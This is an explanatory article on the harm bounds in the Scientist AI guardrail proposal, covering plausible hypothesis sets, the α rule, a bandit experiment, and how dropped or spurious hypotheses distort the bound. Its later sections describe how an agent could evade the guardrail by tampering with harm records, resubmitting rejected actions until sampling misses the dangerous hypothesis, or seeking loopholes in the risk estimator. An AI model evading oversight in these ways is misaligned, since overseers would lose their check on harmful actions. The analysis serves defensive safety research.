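# Dropped and Spurious Hypotheses in Conservative AI Harm Bounds

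## Harm bounds and the two errors an approximate posterior can make

A conservative harm bound is an upper estimate of the probability that an action will cause harm. To compute it, a system takes the highest probability of harm under any account of the world that still fits the evidence. If the bound exceeds a fixed threshold, the system blocks the action. No computer can list every such account, so a real system has to work from an approximate list, which can omit accounts that fit the evidence or include accounts that don't. These two errors affect the bound differently.

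### The Scientist AI proposal

The bound comes from Yoshua Bengio's work and is part of a larger design he calls Scientist AI. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that explains the world rather than acting in it. A world model generates theories that explain the observed data, and an inference machine uses those theories to answer questions with probabilities. Neither component is meant to have goals of its own. Bengio and his colleagues expect such a system to help human scientists and to help researchers build more capable AI safely. They also suggest using it as a guardrail that checks a less trustworthy AI agent's proposed actions.

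The design has since changed. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) builds it around a Predictor, a neural network that estimates the probability that a given statement is true. Before the system releases an answer, the Predictor estimates the probability of harm if the system releases it and if the system withholds it. If the first estimate exceeds the second by too much, the system withholds the answer. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* gives a toy example in which a user asks whether a procedure would yield five grams of a deadly toxin. The Predictor estimates a 55% chance that the procedure would work and a 30% chance that releasing this number would lead to harm, so the system withholds the prediction.

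Bengio launched the non-profit LawZero in June 2025 to build the system. In September 2026 it secured 300 million Canadian dollars from the governments of Canada and Germany, according to BetaKit's *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany*. The system does not exist yet. *The Scientist AI*, LawZero's non-technical overview by Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, says that the work is under way and that "much remains to be done".

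### Prior, likelihood and posterior

A hypothesis, or theory, is a complete candidate account of how the world produces the data. It also gives a probability of harm for each action. Because the meaning of "harm" is uncertain, the proposal includes hypotheses about that too. In *Towards a Cautious Scientist AI with Convergent Safety Bounds* (February 2024), Bengio argued against asking people to label examples of harm, because a system could too easily overfit them. He proposed that the system consider every plausible interpretation of the word instead.

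Each hypothesis starts with a prior, the probability it has before any data arrive. Bengio suggests a prior that favours short hypotheses: if a hypothesis takes L bits to write down in some chosen language, its prior is proportional to 2^(−L), so every extra bit halves it. This is Occam's razor in numerical form. The data then enter through the likelihood, which is the probability that the hypothesis assigned to the data that in fact turned up. Bayes' rule multiplies the two and rescales the products so that they sum to one:

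p(H) = P(H) × P(D | H) / Σ P(H′) × P(D | H′)

Here P(H) is the prior of hypothesis H, D is the data, P(D | H) is the likelihood, and the sum in the denominator runs over all hypotheses H′. The result, p, is the exact posterior, the probability of each hypothesis given the data.

Suppose there are only two hypotheses, and one takes three more bits to write down than the other, so its prior is one eighth as large. If the longer hypothesis makes the observed data sixteen times as probable, its posterior is 2/3 and the shorter one's is 1/3. The shorter hypothesis is now less probable than it was, but it hasn't been refuted.

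That leftover third is the reason for the construction. Ordinary training methods score a neural network on how well it fits the data, so a network that represents only one well-fitting hypothesis scores as well as one that represents several. Bengio points out that more data may not fix this. Even an unlimited supply of passive observations can leave several causal models that fit everything observed but predict different results from an intervention. An AI agent's actions are interventions, so a system that represents only one of those models can assign high probability to a false prediction about what its next action will do.

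### From a committee to a bound

A system that keeps several hypotheses must choose how to combine their estimates of how likely an action is to cause harm. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) uses a committee to explain this choice. The members are all wise, and their theories fit the available data equally well. One member has the correct theory, but nobody knows which one. Each member states the probability of harm if the action goes ahead.

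The committee could average its members' probabilities, giving each member equal weight. This works well enough when the majority agrees with the member who is right. When that member is in the minority, the average can be low even though the true probability of harm is high. The committee could instead use the most pessimistic member's probability. This is at least as high as the correct member's, so it is an upper bound on the true probability of harm, whoever is right.

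Hypotheses are not equally credible, and if all of them were considered, at least one would always predict disaster. The harm bound therefore uses only the plausible set, which contains the hypotheses with enough posterior probability to be worth considering. The bound is the highest probability of harm that any hypothesis in this set gives for the action. The posterior predictive harm is the average probability of harm over all hypotheses, each weighted by its posterior probability. A guardrail can compare either number with its threshold.

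The argument for the bound depends on the true hypothesis being in the plausible set. Bengio and his co-authors prove that, under stated conditions, it is in the set with high probability when the posterior is exact. One condition is that the true hypothesis has a prior probability above zero, because no amount of data can raise a probability of zero. Bengio's essay also assumes that the data are genuine and not consistently erroneous.

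### A worked case

An example with invented figures shows how far apart the two numbers can be. Three hypotheses, A, B and C, share nearly all of the posterior. A fourth, S, fits the data so badly that it gets only about one millionth.

| Hypothesis | Exact posterior | Harm from action 1 | Harm from action 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.62 | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| B | 0.30 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| C | 0.08 | 0.40 | 0.02 |
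| S | about 0.000001 | not needed | 0.90 |

The guardrail rejects any action whose estimated harm exceeds 0.10. The plausible set is A, B and C, and any cut-off between one in a million and 0.08 would give the same set.

For action 1 the posterior predictive harm is

0.62 × 0.001 + 0.30 × 0.01 + 0.08 × 0.40 = 0.00062 + 0.003 + 0.032 ≈ 0.036.

Whatever harm S predicts for action 1, it can add at most a millionth to the average. A guardrail that uses the average permits the action. The harm bound is the largest of 0.001, 0.01 and 0.40, which is 0.40, so a guardrail that uses the bound rejects the action. A system that used only the most probable hypothesis would have estimated the harm at 0.001 and permitted the action.

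Rejecting action 1 may not be the better verdict. On the evidence, there is a 92% chance that either A or B is true and the action is close to harmless, in which case the bound has blocked it unnecessarily. There is also an 8% chance that C is true, in which case the average has allowed an action that causes harm 40% of the time. The average is the better guide for someone who can tolerate an occasional loss and wants a net gain over many decisions, while the bound suits cases where even one loss is unacceptable.

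Both guardrails permit action 2, because its average harm is about 0.005 and its bound is 0.02. S predicts harm from this action with probability 0.90, but S is not in the plausible set.

The threshold of 0.10 applies to each action separately, so it is lenient for an agent that acts repeatedly. Bengio and colleagues calculate that 25 consecutive actions, each with a harm probability of 0.1, have a probability of about 0.93 of causing harm at least once.

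Published descriptions of the Scientist AI guardrail differ on which of the two numbers it uses, so anyone assessing one should check that first. Bengio's essay and the committee paper develop the maximum. The 2025 proposal by Bengio and colleagues uses both, since its guardrail would raise a warning if the estimated probability of harm crosses a threshold or if harm is plausible under any reasonable interpretation of the safety goals. The 2026 guardrail applies its threshold to the Predictor's probabilities, which are closer to the average because the Predictor approximates the posterior's answer to a query. With the figures above, such a guardrail could permit action 1 even if all its probabilities were correct.

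### Errors in the approximation

So far the posterior p has been exact. In practice the space of hypotheses is infinite and the sum in the denominator of Bayes' rule cannot be computed, so a system computes an approximate posterior q and draws its plausible set from q. Bengio plans to train a neural network to produce q. More computing power should then bring q closer to p, even without more data.

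Bengio sorts the errors q can make into three kinds. His terms come from picturing probability as a landscape, where each hypothesis has a position, the height there is its probability, and the peaks are called modes.

- A missing mode is a hypothesis that is plausible under p and has little or no probability under q. The approximation has dropped it.
- A spurious mode is a hypothesis that is implausible under p and has substantial probability under q.
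- Locally inaccurate probabilities occur when q has the right hypotheses and their numerical values are slightly off.

He considers the last of these the easiest to address. Further training can reduce it, and developers can estimate its size from the training error and put confidence intervals around the probabilities. It also has little effect on the harm bound. If q gave C a probability of 0.06 instead of 0.08 and gave the difference to A, the average harm of action 1 would fall from 0.036 to 0.028, but the bound would stay at 0.40 because the probabilities only determine which hypotheses are in the set. A slight inaccuracy can change the bound only when a hypothesis is close to the cut-off. The main concerns are therefore dropped and spurious hypotheses, and C and S are the obvious candidates in the example.

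Bengio considers missing modes the "really serious danger", because a system that lacks the hypothesis that predicts harm can be confidently wrong about harm. Spurious modes on their own "would not be too worrisome", in his view. They could make the system overly cautious by leading it to reject an action because of a hypothesis that deserves no credence, but the correct hypothesis would still be among those it uses.

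Bengio adds that spurious hypotheses are easier to detect than dropped ones. A developer can sample hypotheses from the network and check each one against the data. A spurious hypothesis will fail the check, and the developer can use that failure to correct the network. Sampling does not expose a dropped hypothesis, because the network gives it almost no probability and so almost never produces it. The 2025 proposal compares searching for modes to a visually impaired person trying to find every mountain in the world with only an altimeter. Reasoning by analogy with known mountains helps, and so does luck, but only visiting every spot would guarantee finding them all. Bengio's partial remedy is to make sure the system considers the theories people have already written down, so that it misses only what humans have missed too.

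This ranking of the errors is plausible but needs testing, since Bengio supports it with an argument and no measurements. The argument assumes that spurious hypotheses do not displace any that belong in the set. Bengio also does not say how much extra caution they would cause, and a guardrail that blocked nearly everything would be of little use. The committee paper lists both issues among its open problems, as how to limit overcaution and how to correct conservatively for the errors of a learned predictor.

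The 2026 safety theorem does not settle the question either. Bengio and colleagues use it to argue that training is unlikely to produce a Predictor that would have to underestimate harm in a coordinated way across many queries. They expressly exclude harms from honest, uncoordinated mistakes due to a lack of data or compute. Missing a plausible hypothesis because training stopped too soon is one such mistake.

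Anyone setting a harm bound should first write it down for an exact posterior, to show what an approximation should reproduce. They should then work out how a dropped hypothesis and a spurious one would each change the bound, and decide which error to risk and what consequences to accept. That decision guides the choice of inference method, since methods differ in the error they tend to make. The chosen method then needs to be tested for whether it keeps the hypotheses it should, and any safety margin has to be based on the results.

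## Writing the bound when the posterior is exact

Bengio and colleagues prove two versions of the harm bound for a system that could compute the exact posterior, one for independent data and one for data of any kind. These are Propositions 3.3 and 4.5 in their 2025 paper at the Conference on Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence, and Propositions 3.4 and 4.6 in their 2024 preprint.

Let T be the true hypothesis, and let h(H) be the probability of harm that a hypothesis H assigns to the action under review. The guardrail needs an upper bound on h(T) that it can compute without identifying T.

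### Independent data

Data are independent and identically distributed when every observation is a fresh draw from one fixed distribution, as with repeated throws of the same die. If the data are of this kind, the true hypothesis T has a positive prior, and no two hypotheses predict exactly the same data, then with probability one the posterior of T tends to 1, and after some finite number of observations N, T becomes and remains the most probable hypothesis. Bengio and colleagues derive this result from a theorem that J. L. Doob published in 1949.

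Proposition 3.3 turns this into a harm bound. For each hypothesis, multiply the posterior by the harm probability, and let M be the hypothesis with the largest product. M is cautious but still plausible, because a hypothesis needs both a fair posterior and a high harm prediction to come out on top. After N observations, h(M) is at least as large as h(T). The proof takes two lines:

p(M) × h(M) ≥ p(T) × h(T), because M has the largest product;

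p(M) ≤ p(T), because T is now the most probable hypothesis.

If M's posterior is no larger than T's and its product is no smaller, its harm probability can't be smaller either.

The proof gives no value for N, and this is its weak point. In the running example, the products for action 1 are 0.00062 for A, 0.003 for B and 0.032 for C, so M is C and the bound is 0.40, as before. For action 2 the products are 0.00062, 0.003 and 0.0016, so M is B and the bound is 0.01. But if C is true, the probability of harm is 0.02. The bound is then too low because C is not yet the most probable hypothesis, and the figures don't show whether the true hypothesis has become the most probable. The error can be much larger. If C had a posterior of 0.005 and predicted harm from action 2 with probability 0.5, B would still have the larger product, and the bound would stay at 0.01.

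N depends on how differently the hypotheses predict the data. Each observation changes the logarithm of the ratio between T's posterior and a rival's, and the average change is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of the difference between two distributions. Suppose T is a fair coin and the rival is a coin that lands heads 60% of the time. The log ratio grows by an average of about 0.02 per throw, so T needs about 340 throws to become a thousand times as probable as a rival that started level with it. A guardrail matters most in rare situations, and a rival that differs from T only in those situations remains plausible for far longer.

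### A floor under the posterior of the truth

An agent's observations are not independent, because they depend on its earlier actions, which depend on what it observed before. The true hypothesis may therefore never come to dominate the posterior. For this case, Bengio and colleagues prove the weaker result that the true hypothesis's posterior probability is unlikely to fall below a certain floor.

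The argument uses the reciprocal of T's posterior, 1/p(T), which rises when the evidence counts against the truth. This reciprocal is a supermartingale, which means that, given everything observed so far, its expected next value is no higher than its present value. For example, suppose T is the hypothesis that a coin is fair, the only rival hypothesis is that it lands heads 90% of the time, and each has a prior of 0.5. The reciprocal starts at 2. Heads lowers T's posterior to about 0.36 and raises the reciprocal to 2.8, while tails raises the posterior to about 0.83 and lowers the reciprocal to 1.2. Since T is true, the two outcomes are equally likely, so the reciprocal's expected value after the toss is (2.8 + 1.2)/2 = 2, the same as its starting value.

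The same cancellation happens with any number of hypotheses. Each observation multiplies the reciprocal by the probability that all the hypotheses together gave that observation, divided by the probability that T gave it. To find the expected value of this ratio, we weight each possible observation by its probability under T, which cancels the denominator and leaves a sum of probabilities that is at most 1.

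A result called Ville's inequality completes the argument. If a supermartingale is never negative, the probability that it ever reaches k times its starting value is at most 1/k. The reciprocal starts at 1/P(T), where P(T) is the prior of the truth. Setting k to 1/δ gives Proposition 4.2:

With probability at least 1 − δ, p(T) ≥ δ × P(T) at every time.

With δ = 0.05, the posterior of the truth has at most a 5% chance of ever falling below one twentieth of its prior. Bengio and colleagues compare the reciprocal of this posterior to the price of a share that nobody can expect to profit from holding. The price can have at most a 5% chance of ever rising twentyfold, because otherwise an investor could buy at the start, sell at that point and make money on average.

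The factor δ can't be improved in general. In the paper's counterexample, two hypotheses disagree only about the first observation. The true hypothesis gives one outcome probability δ, and its rival gives that outcome probability 1. If the outcome occurs, which happens with probability δ, the posterior of the true hypothesis drops to about δ times its prior, provided that prior was small. It stays there because no later observation can separate the two hypotheses.

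Proposition 4.3 gets a first harm bound from the floor. Since p(T) is at least δ × P(T), dividing p(T) × h(T) by δ × P(T) gives a number no smaller than h(T). Nobody can compute p(T) × h(T), but the largest such product over all hypotheses is at least as big:

h(T) ≤ largest value of p(H) × h(H), divided by δ × P(T).

This bound is valid but often too loose to be useful. If A, B, C and S in the running example each had a prior of about 0.25, and δ were 0.05, the divisor would be 0.0125. The bound for action 1 would be 0.032/0.0125 = 2.56, which is uninformative because a probability can't exceed 1. The bound for action 2 would be 0.003/0.0125 = 0.24, so a guardrail with a threshold of 0.10 would reject it, even though its harm probability is 0.02 or less under A, B and C.

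### The plausible set and the α rule

Proposition 4.5 is tighter because it uses the floor only to decide which hypotheses to consult, and then takes their harm probabilities as they stand. To build the plausible set, rank the hypotheses from most to least probable and choose a number α between 0 and 1. A hypothesis stays if its posterior is at least α times the summed posterior of itself and all the more probable hypotheses. With α = 0.05 the running example gives:

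| Hypothesis | Posterior | Sum down to this row | 0.05 × sum | In the set? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.031 | yes |
| B | 0.30 | 0.92 | 0.046 | yes |
| C | 0.08 | 1.00 | 0.050 | yes |
| S | about 0.000001 | 1.00 | 0.050 | no |

The set is the same as before, so the harm bound is still 0.40 for action 1 and 0.02 for action 2. The requirement rises down the list while the posteriors fall, so every hypothesis after the first failure also fails. The set always includes the most probable hypothesis, and at α = 1 it includes no others. It is always finite, and with α = 0.05 and a leading posterior of 0.62, it can hold at most ten hypotheses, however many the full collection contains.

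The running sum never exceeds 1, so any hypothesis with a posterior of at least α is in the set. With probability at least 1 − δ, the posterior of T is at least δ × P(T) at every time (Proposition 4.2). When this holds and α is smaller than δ × P(T), T is in the set at every time (Proposition 4.4), so the maximum over the set is at least h(T) (Proposition 4.5). The 1 − δ covers all times and all actions together, so a guardrail can check any number of actions without weakening the guarantee.

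The guarantee has three conditions:

- The true hypothesis is in the collection and has a positive prior.
- The collection is countable, which means that one could list its members one after another.
- α is smaller than δ times the prior of the true hypothesis.

If the true hypothesis has no positive prior probability, the posterior may never converge, even with unlimited independent data. Bengio and colleagues give the example of a fair coin and two hypotheses, one that it is biased towards heads and the other that it is equally biased towards tails. The posterior never stops swinging between near certainty of one and near certainty of the other.

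Countability is a mild condition in principle. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021) point out in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, which introduced the α rule, that the set of all computer programs is countable.

All of this also assumes that the exact posterior is available. In a post introducing the paper by Bengio and colleagues on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research, one co-author conceded that obtaining such a posterior is probably the hard part. The co-author described the goal as "a safety case involving proofs" rather than a formal proof of safety. The α rule adds to the difficulty, since Bengio and colleagues consider the plausible set much harder to approximate than the posterior alone.

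### The prior of the truth is unknown

The third condition is easy to misread, because α = 0.05 does not give 95% confidence. If the four hypotheses in the running example each had a prior of about 0.25, α = 0.05 would require δ to be above 0.05/0.25 = 0.2, so the guarantee would hold with a probability just under 80%. For 95%, α must be below 0.0125. That gives the same plausible set here only because S is so improbable.

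The bound quickly becomes more conservative as the number of hypotheses grows. With 1,024 equally likely hypotheses, the truth has a prior of 1/1,024, or about 0.00098, so for δ = 0.05, α must be below 0.05/1,024, or about 0.00005. A hypothesis with one twenty-thousandth of the posterior can then stay in the set and block an action. If α were instead kept at 0.05, the rule would admit only 20 of the 1,024 hypotheses before any data arrive, and since all of them are equally probable, an arbitrary tie-break would decide which 20.

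If the prior favours short hypotheses and the true hypothesis is long, α must be extremely small. A true hypothesis that takes 100 bits to write down has a prior of about 2^(−100), so α must be below 4 × 10^(−32). The same cut-off applies to every hypothesis, so a ten-bit hypothesis could stay in the set even after contrary evidence had removed almost all of its posterior probability.

Cohen and colleagues recommend setting α a few orders of magnitude below the prior of the truth, and they accept that someone must estimate that prior. Choosing α and δ amounts to claiming that the prior of the truth exceeds α/δ. With α = 0.001 and δ = 0.05, it must exceed 0.02. Under the prior that favors short hypotheses, this means the truth about the world takes roughly five bits to write down, which is implausibly few for a world model. A guardrail with these settings may still work well, but Proposition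 4.5 doesn't guarantee it.

The rule can still be practical when α is tiny. Cohen and colleagues tested it on a toy problem in which a program learns to imitate a travel agent who recommends restaurants to three fussy clients. There were 531,441 possible models of the agent, and α was 10^(−14). The program acted only as far as every model in its set agreed, and otherwise it asked the agent. No client quit in 20 runs of 32,768 steps each, and the program asked the agent an average of about 487 times per run, or about 4% of the times a client needed a recommendation.

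Two features of the problem made this possible. Each model was a list of twelve probabilities for choices the agent made repeatedly, so ordinary data soon distinguished the models. The program could also ask for help, whereas a guardrail with nobody to consult can only block.

### A set that needs no such knowledge

Proposition 4.2 suggests a way round the unknown prior. It compares the posterior of the truth with the prior of the truth, and anyone can make the same comparison for every hypothesis. So keep H whenever

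p(H) ≥ δ × P(H).

The true hypothesis passes this test at every time with probability at least 1 − δ, for any positive prior on it, and the test has no α to set.

Statisticians already use this construction. In *Confidence sequences for sampling without replacement*, Waudby-Smith and Ramdas (2020) prove that the ratio of prior to posterior at the true value is a martingale, so its expected next value equals its current value. They use it to build a confidence sequence, a series of sets, one per observation, that all contain the true value with a stated probability. *Gambling-Based Confidence Sequences for Bounded Random Vectors* (2024) repeats the result in the same general form.

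In one example, Waudby-Smith and Ramdas draw balls from an urn that holds 650 green and 350 red. After 61 draws, they can conclude with 95% confidence that green is in the majority. The coverage holds for any prior that rules nothing out and is fixed before the data are seen, though a poor prior makes the confidence sets wider.

This looks like exactly what a harm bound needs. Unfortunately, the urn has a feature that world models lack. The only question is how many balls of each colour it contains, and the draws bear directly on the answer. With world models, the question is what an action will do, possibly one that nobody has ever taken. Bayes' rule shows why this matters. Dividing the posterior of H by its prior gives

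p(H) / P(H) = P(D | H) / Σ P(H′) × P(D | H′).

The prior of H cancels, so the ratio depends only on how well H fits the data compared with the average over all hypotheses. Any hypothesis that fits the data as well as the truth therefore has the same ratio, and it is in the set whenever the truth is.

We can see the damage by adding a hypothesis K to the running example. K is identical to A except for an extra clause under which action 2 is certain to cause disaster. The clause takes 20 bits to write down, so K's prior is about a millionth of A's. Nobody has taken action 2 yet, so K fits the data exactly as well as A. The table compares the α rule at α = 0.01 with the prior-ratio rule at δ = 0.05.

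| Hypothesis | Prior | Posterior | Posterior ÷ prior | α rule | Prior-ratio rule | Harm from action 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.25 | 0.62 | 2.48 | in | in | 0.001 |
| B | 0.25 | 0.30 | 1.20 | in | in | 0.01 |
| C | 0.25 | 0.08 | 0.32 | in | in | 0.02 |
| S | 0.25 | 0.000001 | 0.000004 | out | out | 0.90 |
| K | 0.0000002 | 0.0000006 | 2.48 | out | in | 1.00 |

S and K have similar posteriors for different reasons. S started out credible and the data refuted it, while K was far-fetched and the data provide no evidence for or against it. The prior-ratio rule removes S and keeps K, so the bound for action 2 rises from 0.02 to 1.

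Taking action 2 without a disaster would refute K, but a rich collection contains a similar hypothesis for every untried action. The bound is then 1 for each of these actions, so the guardrail blocks them all. The prior-ratio set excludes hypotheses that fit the data badly, but it keeps all the hypotheses that would have to be excluded before the bound could permit a new action.

The α rule avoids this in the table because it takes account of K's low prior. But it excludes K only because α is far above δ times K's prior, so the guarantee doesn't cover the case in which K is true. If α is low enough for the guarantee to cover a long true hypothesis, the rule can include contrived hypotheses too. Suppose the truth takes L bits and holds most of the posterior, and a contrived version of it takes k extra bits. The contrived version then has about 2^(−k) of the posterior, and α has to be below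 δ × 2^(−L) for the guarantee to cover the truth. With δ = 0.05, the rule excludes the contrived version only if k is more than about L + 4. If the truth takes 100 bits, the disaster clause added to it would have to take more than about 104.

So neither rule gives both a guarantee and a usable bound when the collection is rich and the truth is complicated. Bengio and colleagues warn that some simple hypotheses may predict harm from harmless actions and still fit any amount of data. They suggest that a mentor could demonstrate harmless behaviour to the agent, but a demonstration refutes hypotheses like K only for the actions the mentor takes.

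Keeping hypotheses that the data can't separate can help the guardrail block tampering with records. Suppose "harm" means under T that harm occurred, and under a rival that somebody recorded harm. While the recording works, the two predict the same data, so their posteriors stay in the same proportion as their priors. If the recording fails, the data favour the rival, because the data consist of what was recorded. An agent could exploit this by tampering with the records. As Bengio and colleagues point out, a small enough α very probably keeps both hypotheses in the set until the first failure. If tampering is harmful under T, the guardrail has a chance to block the first attempt.

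### The exploding-bandit experiment

Bengio and colleagues tested the bounds in a simulation small enough to compute the posterior exactly. At each step, an agent picks one of ten options, called arms, and receives a reward. The agent can see which of ten features each arm has, but a hidden list of ten zeros and ones determines which features count. An arm's average reward is the number of its features that count, and each reward includes random noise with a variance of 1. Each of the 2^10 = 1,024 possible lists is a hypothesis, and all are equally likely at the start.

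The agent favours arms with a high expected reward but sometimes picks others. If a single reward exceeds a fixed limit, the bandit explodes and the episode ends, which counts as a death. The limit is an estimate of how high the best arm's average reward is expected to be, so the most rewarding arms tend to be the most dangerous. This imitates a conflict between profit and safety. An episode lasts at most 25 steps and ends early if the guardrail rejects all ten arms.

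Four guardrails each reject an arm when their estimate of its harm exceeds a threshold C. One uses the harm probability under the true hypothesis, which a real system would not have. Another uses the posterior predictive harm, and the other two use the bounds from Propositions 3.3 and 4.5. The results are averages over 10,000 episodes.

| Guardrail | Deaths | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Cheating | near zero for small C, high at C = 0.1 | generally higher than with posterior predictive harm |
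| Posterior predictive harm | zero for small C, frequent for larger C | generally lower than with cheating |
| Proposition 4.5, α near 1 | frequent | rises with α up to a point, then starts to fall at C = 0.1 |
| Proposition 4.5, middling α | roughly as with posterior predictive harm | roughly as with posterior predictive harm |
| Proposition 4.5, α near 0 | few | low |
| Proposition 3.3 | few | low |

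When α is near 0, the plausible set is large and the guardrail rejects almost every arm, even at the more permissive thresholds. It rejects few arms when α is near 1. The agent then earns more for a while, but at C = 0.1 it dies so early that its total reward starts to fall. Proposition 3.3 is about as cautious as Proposition 4.5 with a low α, although the simulation violates both of its assumptions, because the data are not independent and different hidden lists can predict the same rewards.

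At the intermediate values of α, which a developer would want to use, the harm bound has no clear advantage over the plain average. Sometimes it gives more deaths and less reward, and sometimes the reverse. This is one toy problem with a simple set of hypotheses and no contrived ones, so it can't settle which estimate is better in general, but it does show that taking a maximum is not enough to make a guardrail safer than one that averages.

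The theorem is little help in choosing α here. With 1,024 equally likely hypotheses, the guaranteed probability that the bound holds is 1 − 1,024 × α. This falls to zero at α ≈ 0.001, and larger values have no guarantee.

Bengio and colleagues therefore measured how often the bound was at least as high as the true harm probability when the agent picked arms at random, with no guardrail and no explosions. At larger values of α, the bound held much more often than the theorem guarantees.

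The good overall figure came from the less dangerous arms. For arms with a true harm probability of 0.5, a large α usually gave an estimate that was too low. The same pattern appears in the 2024 preprint by Bengio and colleagues, which set the explosion limit separately for each episode. This is probably because a large α leaves only a few leading hypotheses in the set. When an arm is unusually dangerous, most of the hypotheses that still fit the data underestimate its danger.

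A developer who looked only at how often the bound holds overall would have approved a bound that usually fails on the dangerous actions it is meant to stop. Even with an exact posterior, developers have to measure the success rate for those actions separately.

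## How a dropped hypothesis makes the bound too low

Suppose the approximate posterior q leaves C out of the running example and divides its 8% between A and B in proportion to their size. A then has a probability of 0.62/0.92 ≈ 0.674, and B has 0.326. For action 1 the average harm becomes

0.674 × 0.001 + 0.326 × 0.01 ≈ 0.004,

compared with 0.036 under the exact posterior. The harm bound is now the larger of 0.001 and 0.01, so it falls from 0.40 to 0.01. Both guardrails now permit the action, since C was the only hypothesis that put the bound above the threshold of 0.10.

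Proposition 4.5 doesn't prevent this. It relies on a lower bound on p(T), and q(T) can be zero even when p(T) is well above that bound.

### How far the bound falls

Let m be the exact posterior of the dropped hypothesis. Dropping it lowers the average by m times the difference between the harm it predicts and the average harm under the remaining hypotheses. Here that is 0.08 × (0.40 − 0.004) ≈ 0.032. The average falls by at most m, so dropping an improbable hypothesis has little effect on it.

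The bound falls by the harm that the dropped hypothesis predicts minus the highest harm that any retained hypothesis predicts, which is 0.40 − 0.01 = 0.39. This fall doesn't depend on the posterior m, so it would be the same whether C had half of the posterior or only just enough to be in the plausible set.

| Posterior used for action 1 | Average harm | Harm bound |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | 0.036 | 0.40 |
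| C dropped | 0.004 | 0.01 |
| C reduced to 0.049 | 0.023 | 0.01 |
| A dropped | 0.092 | 0.40 |

Dropping A removes 62% of the posterior and doesn't change the bound. So if a developer reports that q captures 92% of the posterior, the average can be too low by at most 0.08, but the bound could be wrong by almost any amount.

The third row shows that C can be dropped even when its probability under q isn't close to zero. With α = 0.05, C needs a probability of at least 0.05 to stay in the set. At 0.051 the bound is 0.40, and at 0.049 it is 0.01. A developer can allow for q understating C's probability by lowering α. At α = 0.025, C would stay in the set even if q understated its probability by a factor of three. Lowering α doesn't help with a hypothesis that has almost no probability under q, because a cut-off low enough to keep it would also keep nearly every other hypothesis.

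The exploding-bandit experiment by Bengio and colleagues provides some evidence of this effect, since it produced low bounds for dangerous arms. However, a large α removed the hypotheses in that experiment, and the posterior was exact.

### When dropping a hypothesis is harmless

Dropping a hypothesis doesn't change the bound for an action if some retained hypothesis predicts at least as much harm from that action. In the example, C predicts more harm than A or B from both actions, so the system could drop A, B, or both without changing either bound.

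Dropping a hypothesis can lower the bound without changing the guardrail's decision. Without C, the bound for action 2 falls from 0.02 to 0.01, but the guardrail permits the action either way. If the plausible set also contained a close variant of C that predicted harm from action 1 with probability 0.35, dropping C would lower the bound to 0.35 and the guardrail would still reject the action. A large collection will often contain such variants. The problem is serious when a whole family of similar hypotheses is lost, which is usually what happens when a mode is missing.

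Whether dropping a hypothesis is harmless also depends on which actions the agent proposes. If only A predicted serious harm from some action 3, dropping A would matter as soon as an agent proposed that action. An agent that keeps looking for actions the guardrail will permit is likely to find such actions, since a dropped hypothesis makes some dangerous actions look safe. Bengio and colleagues list this as an open problem, asking how to ensure that the agent has not learned to find loopholes in the risk estimator.

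### Three places where a system can lose a hypothesis

Suppose C is the hypothesis that a relief valve in a chemical plant sticks in hard frost, and action 1 is to run the plant at high pressure tonight. C can be missing from the calculation for three reasons, and each needs a different fix.

**The hypothesis class never contained C.** If no hypothesis in the class includes temperature, C has a prior of zero, and more data or computing power can't help. Bengio and colleagues note that when the data are independent and the class doesn't contain the truth, the posterior concentrates on the hypotheses whose predictions are closest to the truth. After a run of mild winters, a hypothesis that leaves out frost could come very close.

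The 2026 design by Bengio and colleagues requires the class to contain at least one correct causal model. They defend this by allowing descriptions of any length in natural language, mathematics or code, which should be able to express every known scientific model. That defence is reasonable for the class as defined, but in practice a neural network has to write the hypotheses out, so a theory too long for the network to write is effectively excluded. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge in their 2025 proposal that researchers had so far tried the relevant methods only on domain-specific theories short enough for a fairly small network to generate.

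**The approximation gave the hypothesis too little probability.** Here C has a posterior probability of 0.08 under p and almost zero under q. Training may have stopped before reaching C, or the training objective may favour concentrating probability on a few hypotheses.

Limited computing power can also make q underweight some hypotheses. To score a hypothesis, the system must work out how probable it makes the data, and for a detailed hypothesis this can require so much computation that the system has to estimate it. Bengio and colleagues expect these estimates to be too low for such hypotheses, which then get too little posterior probability. They use this to explain why a system with limited computing power would rely on chemistry for large molecules, where calculations from quantum physics are infeasible. This is sensible for most predictions, but it can make a harm bound too low if the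 detailed hypothesis predicts harm and its simpler substitute does not.

**The search at run time did not find C.** Even if q is exactly right, the system has to find C among a vast number of hypotheses while an action waits for approval. Suppose it draws 30 hypotheses at random from the posterior and takes the highest harm among them. Each draw misses C with probability 0.92, so all 30 miss it with probability 0.92^30 ≈ 0.08. The system would then permit action 1 in about one check out of twelve.

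If the guardrail makes fresh draws for every check, an agent could also resubmit the rejected action. Over ten attempts, the chance that at least one gets through is about 57%. The guardrail should therefore save the hypotheses it finds and reuse them in later checks.

Less probable hypotheses take far more draws to find. A 99% chance of finding C takes 56 draws, while the same chance of finding a hypothesis with a posterior of 0.001 takes about 4,600. The guarantee for 1,024 equally likely hypotheses required a cut-off of about 0.00005, and a 99% chance of finding a hypothesis with a posterior that low takes about 92,000 draws.

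Bengio suggests a better search, which draws hypotheses from the posterior that would hold if the action did cause harm. By Bayes' rule, this posterior is proportional to p(H) × h(H), the product used in Proposition 3.3. For action 1, C gets about 90% of the probability, so two draws miss it about 1% of the time. This largely solves the search problem in the example, provided the system can sample from that distribution accurately. The search still can't find a hypothesis that q has dropped, because if q(C) is zero, q(C) × h(C) is zero too.

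In the current design, described in the overview by Fornasiere and colleagues, a generator proposes hypotheses and a neutral estimator evaluates them, so the generator doesn't have to be trustworthy. This protects against bad proposals better than against missing ones, because the estimator can mark down a poor hypothesis but can't evaluate one that the generator never proposed. The estimator can answer a question about harm without the generator, but then nobody can see which hypotheses contributed to the answer.

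### Why training does not reveal the omission

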